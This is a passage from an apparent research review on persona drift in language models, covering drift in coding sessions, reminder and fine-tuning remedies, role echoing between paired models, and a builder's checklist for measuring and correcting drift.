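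The researchers copied the session at 12 points and asked each copy an unrelated question, so the questions could not affect the rest of the session. The full set has 25 questions, but the main results use five, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the assistant). Denying any personal preferences scored high, while simply choosing Python scored low.

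For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length and structure. The drift gap is

Δ = (average score after filler) − (average score after the real session)

Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored 2.23 after the filler and 1.40 after the session, a gap of 0.83. The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of the 23 models. Among the 22 models tested at all 12 points, the gap ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B to 0.83 for Haiku and one of Nvidia's models.

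A small gap doesn't necessarily mean the model kept to the cautious persona. Claude Opus 4.1 had a gap of −0.05, but it scored only 0.88 after the filler. It was already stating preferences without the coding session, so it had little room to drift.

The drift also started very early. Ding and colleagues measured the gap in four Claude models near the beginning of the session:

| Agent step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
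|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

The three models that drifted did so mostly by step 25. Across all 57 sessions, tested mainly on Claude Sonnet 5, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly afterwards. "Drift" is a slightly misleading name for what looks more like a quick change of manner. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had about the same effect as the real one, so the cause seems to be the kind of text in the context rather than the history of a particular project.

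Coding agents compact their context by replacing older messages with a summary to save space. This did not restore the original persona. Across 169 compactions, the average gap changed by only −0.03. In the session used to compare the 23 models, however, the researchers took the later measurement 100 steps after each compaction. A model that drifts within 25 steps could have recovered and drifted again by then. The result shows that a builder can't rely on compaction to correct drift, but it doesn't show that the summary itself preserves the drift.

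The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and sometimes on the judge. In tests on parts of the collection, the average gap was 0.62 for Haiku 4.5, 0.49 for GPT-5.5 and 0.04 for Opus 4.8. In September 2026, it was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6. Five judge models gave Sonnet 5 averages from −0.12 to 0.17, so they disagreed on whether it had drifted. All five found more drift in Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than in Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8.

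These results mostly concern voice and self-description. When the researchers asked for the capital of France, 7 times 8 and three other easy facts, the gap was zero in every model but one of the 22, DeepSeek V3, which had returned some empty answers. But these facts were unrelated to the coding sessions, so the test can't rule out changes in answers about the sessions' own subjects, like those Lampinen and colleagues found after the chakra conversation.

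### Restating the persona

Ding and colleagues tried to restore the assistant by inserting a short exchange of about 78 tokens. It reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, then gave an example of a bare one-line command. They compared this with other insertions in ten sessions, using Claude Sonnet 5:

| Text inserted | Average score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
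| Exchange about headings for notes | 1.90 |
| Exchange about unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Exchange about numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Reminder and example | 2.91 |
| Reminder and format rule given twice, without the example | 2.99 |

The reminder worked much better than the unrelated exchanges, though these helped too. It still worked about 100 messages later. Restating the user's original goal for the session helped much less, and its benefit faded. In four older Claude models, a reminder in a recent user message worked better than one in the system prompt.

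But this was an easy test of the reminder. The model is reminded that it has no aesthetic preferences and then asked about its favourites, so it can get full marks just by following the instruction. Similarly, if a builder reminds a model playing Darwin that he has never heard of DNA, a question about DNA will show whether the reminder worked, but not whether the rest of the character has recovered.

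The persona score can also miss practical problems. The researchers asked four older Claude models for a single command with no introduction. All four broke this rule more often after a real session than after filler, by 18 to 53 percentage points. One of them, Opus 4.1, typically gave answers seven to ten times as long as after filler, even though its persona score had barely changed. In this test, the identity reminder alone did not stop the models from adding explanations, and they needed the example as well.

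Sonnet 5 followed four other output formats 82% of the time after a real session, 90% with the reminder and 89% with the exchange about unit conversions. Almost any short, tidy exchange may therefore be enough to fix formatting.

### Why the two coding results differ

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both tested Llama 3.3 70B and found little drift in coding, with a gap of −0.03 in the ContextEcho comparison. The results for Qwen 3 32B are harder to reconcile. It stayed near the assistant persona in the coding conversations of Lu and colleagues, but Ding and colleagues found an average gap of 0.47 and a positive gap in all 57 sessions.

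The most likely explanation is that the researchers measured the persona at different moments. Lu and colleagues recorded activations while the model answered coding questions, a kind of message that keeps it close to its usual assistant persona. Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask about the model's tastes and experiences. A model could keep that persona when asked about code and still answer a personal question differently because of the preceding session.

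The two measures also capture different things. Ding and colleagues tested this by steering Qwen back along the Assistant Axis. The activations moved towards the assistant as intended, but the judge's scores got slightly worse, so a reading on the axis can recover without the answers recovering. The test doesn't show that the axis is irrelevant, because they steered only one layer, whereas Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once to get useful results.

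The studies also differ in who wrote the conversation history. Models in the shorter conversations were continuing their own replies, while every model in the 23-model comparison received a session written by Claude. A GPT or Gemini model may therefore have been imitating Claude's manner rather than drifting on its own. Length is a less convincing explanation, because the gap usually appeared within the first 25 steps.

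A useful experiment would be to ask the ContextEcho questions at the end of the 15-turn coding conversations and record the activations. If the activations stayed near the assistant persona until the model was asked the personal question, the timing of the measurement would explain most of the difference.

### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning may keep a persona steadier than a prompt does. *Point of Order* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2025) compared the two methods in simulations of a US appeals court, a US school board and a New Zealand district council. The personas were based on speakers in transcripts of real meetings. Some models received only a detailed prompt describing the speaker and giving examples of their speech. Others were also fine-tuned on the transcripts.

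To measure drift, the researchers trained a classifier to predict which person had made each remark, then compared its accuracy in the first and last tenths of a simulated meeting. If it identified 30% of a model's remarks correctly in the first tenth and 20% in the last, the change would be 0.10.

The average change, ignoring direction, was 0.128 with prompting and 0.080 with fine-tuning. Fine-tuned models changed less in 12 of 18 comparisons across three models and three kinds of meeting, with and without labels for actions such as proposing a motion. The largest differences were in the court, where one model's accuracy fell by 0.448 during the simulation when prompted and changed by 0.127 when fine-tuned.

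The averages probably understate fine-tuning's advantage, because they count improvement as drift. Fine-tuned speakers often became easier to recognise as the meeting went on. Merrill and Srivastava suggest this is because the models were trained on remarks that followed other dialogue, and a simulation has little dialogue at the start.

The results were less favourable on a second measure, whether a remark could plausibly have come from the intended speaker, even if it could also have come from someone else. Fine-tuned models scored much better overall, but their scores were no more stable. The fine-tuned GPT model's scores changed more than those of the same model with prompting alone.

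The study also shows that a speaker can keep a stable voice without keeping stable beliefs. The researchers checked whether speakers voted in line with their earlier arguments, and found that fine-tuning didn't consistently help. With action labels, Llama's speakers became more recognisable after fine-tuning, but their rate of consistent votes fell from 93% to 74%. The voting measure is rougher, since the judge model agreed with the majority of human annotators only 71% of the time.

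The models saw at most the last 1,024 tokens of the discussion, so these simulations don't test how well a persona remains stable over a very long context. They suggest that fine-tuned personas need less prompting. Removing a statistical profile of the speaker's habits from the prompt raised the fine-tuned models' plausibility score from 0.64 to 0.89. Removing the whole system prompt lowered it to 0.34, so the models still needed some description.

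### When models talk to each other

Conversations between two models carry an extra risk because each model's output becomes the other's input. One model may start to speak as if it had the other's role, which researchers call echoing. For example, a model playing a client who wants advice might start giving it.

Luo and Laban reduced this by recording who had said what, then relabelling the conversation history for each model so that its own turns appeared as "self" and the other model's as "partner". The words and their order stayed the same.

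They compared this with an ordinary role-labelled transcript in three pairs where the same model played both parts. Relabelling reduced average drift by 0.024 to 0.036 for questions about concerns and by 0.031 to 0.042 for emotions. The effect on motivations was smaller in two of the models and not statistically significant in DeepSeek. The effect on echoing was much clearer. Across nine pairings, human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with the ordinary transcript and in none with the relabelled one. A judge model still flagged 3% to 24% of the relabelled conversations, so relying on its ratings would have hidden part of the improvement.

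Models also influence each other when they keep their roles. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one model supporting a proposal and the other opposing it. When a model debated a copy of itself, its answers on any topic tended to end up in a characteristic region of embedding space, which Ko and Geiping call an attractor. Similar regions appeared without assigned positions, so the debate roles alone did not cause them.

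They then paired different models and measured how much closer their final answers were than when each had debated itself:

C = 1 − (distance when paired) / (distance when each debates itself)

If two models' final answers are 10 units apart when each debates itself and 7.6 apart when they debate each other, C is 24%. C averaged 23.6% over 17 pairings, so the models usually moved closer without becoming the same. It ranged from 68.0% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to −1.3% for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash, which ended slightly further apart than when each debated itself.

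The influence was often one-sided. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved on average only 27% of the way towards its partners' usual endpoints, while GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%. The 67% figure is less certain because GPT-4.1 nano appears in only one of the 17 listed pairings. Haiku tended to comment on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so more. GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 made their partners more flattering.

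Changes in style did not reliably predict changes in opinion. After every turn, Ko and Geiping had the models complete a questionnaire about the topic. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models often moved towards neutral views whichever side they had to argue, and some GPT models assigned to argue against the proposition came to support it. The embeddings of Grok's answers for the two sides became more similar, but its stated positions stayed far apart. A researcher looking only at the embeddings might have wrongly concluded that the two sides were reaching agreement.

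Two copies of one model can also reinforce each other's habits. Ko and Geiping cite a report from Anthropic that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to messages made largely of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone. Pairing different models might interrupt this loop, but it can also blur the personas. In Luo and Laban's generated dialogues, GPT-4o mini played a client talking to an adviser. When the adviser was also GPT-4o mini, the client's closest match in embedding space was another conversation by the same persona 96% of the time. When the adviser was DeepSeek, the figure was 50%.

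### Choosing and checking a remedy

A builder could proceed as follows:

1. **Decide what has to stay the same.** Write separate questions for the character's voice, opinions and limits of knowledge. Darwin might describe a garden, defend natural selection and respond to a question about genes. Include questions on the subjects users will discuss as well as a few unrelated facts.
2. **Measure normal variation.** Ask each question several times in a new conversation, and again after unrelated text of about the same length as the real conversations. If a score varies by 0.3 points between new conversations, a change of 0.2 is not evidence of drift.
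3. **Test copies of real conversations.** Asking in a copy leaves the original undisturbed. Start within the first few turns, since drift can appear almost at once, and use conversations that the model itself took part in. Also score its ordinary replies, because the persona may hold during normal work and fail only when the subject changes.
4. **Match the remedy to the problem.** If two models are swapping roles, relabel the history. If the persona weakens as the context grows, restate it in a recent message. Fine-tuning is worth the extra work if reminders keep failing and there are enough good examples. Limiting activations requires access to the weights and a direction that represents the intended persona. Starting a new session may also help, but the model loses information about the task.
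5. **Compare the remedy with a control.** Insert an unrelated exchange of the same length and format as the reminder. If it works equally well, the description of the persona isn't what helped.
6. **Check what the remedy doesn't mention.** Use questions that the reminder does not answer, and have a second judge score them. Test the model's main tasks and output formats too. Then repeat the checks further into the conversation. If the persona begins to slip 50 messages after a reminder, insert the next one earlier than that.
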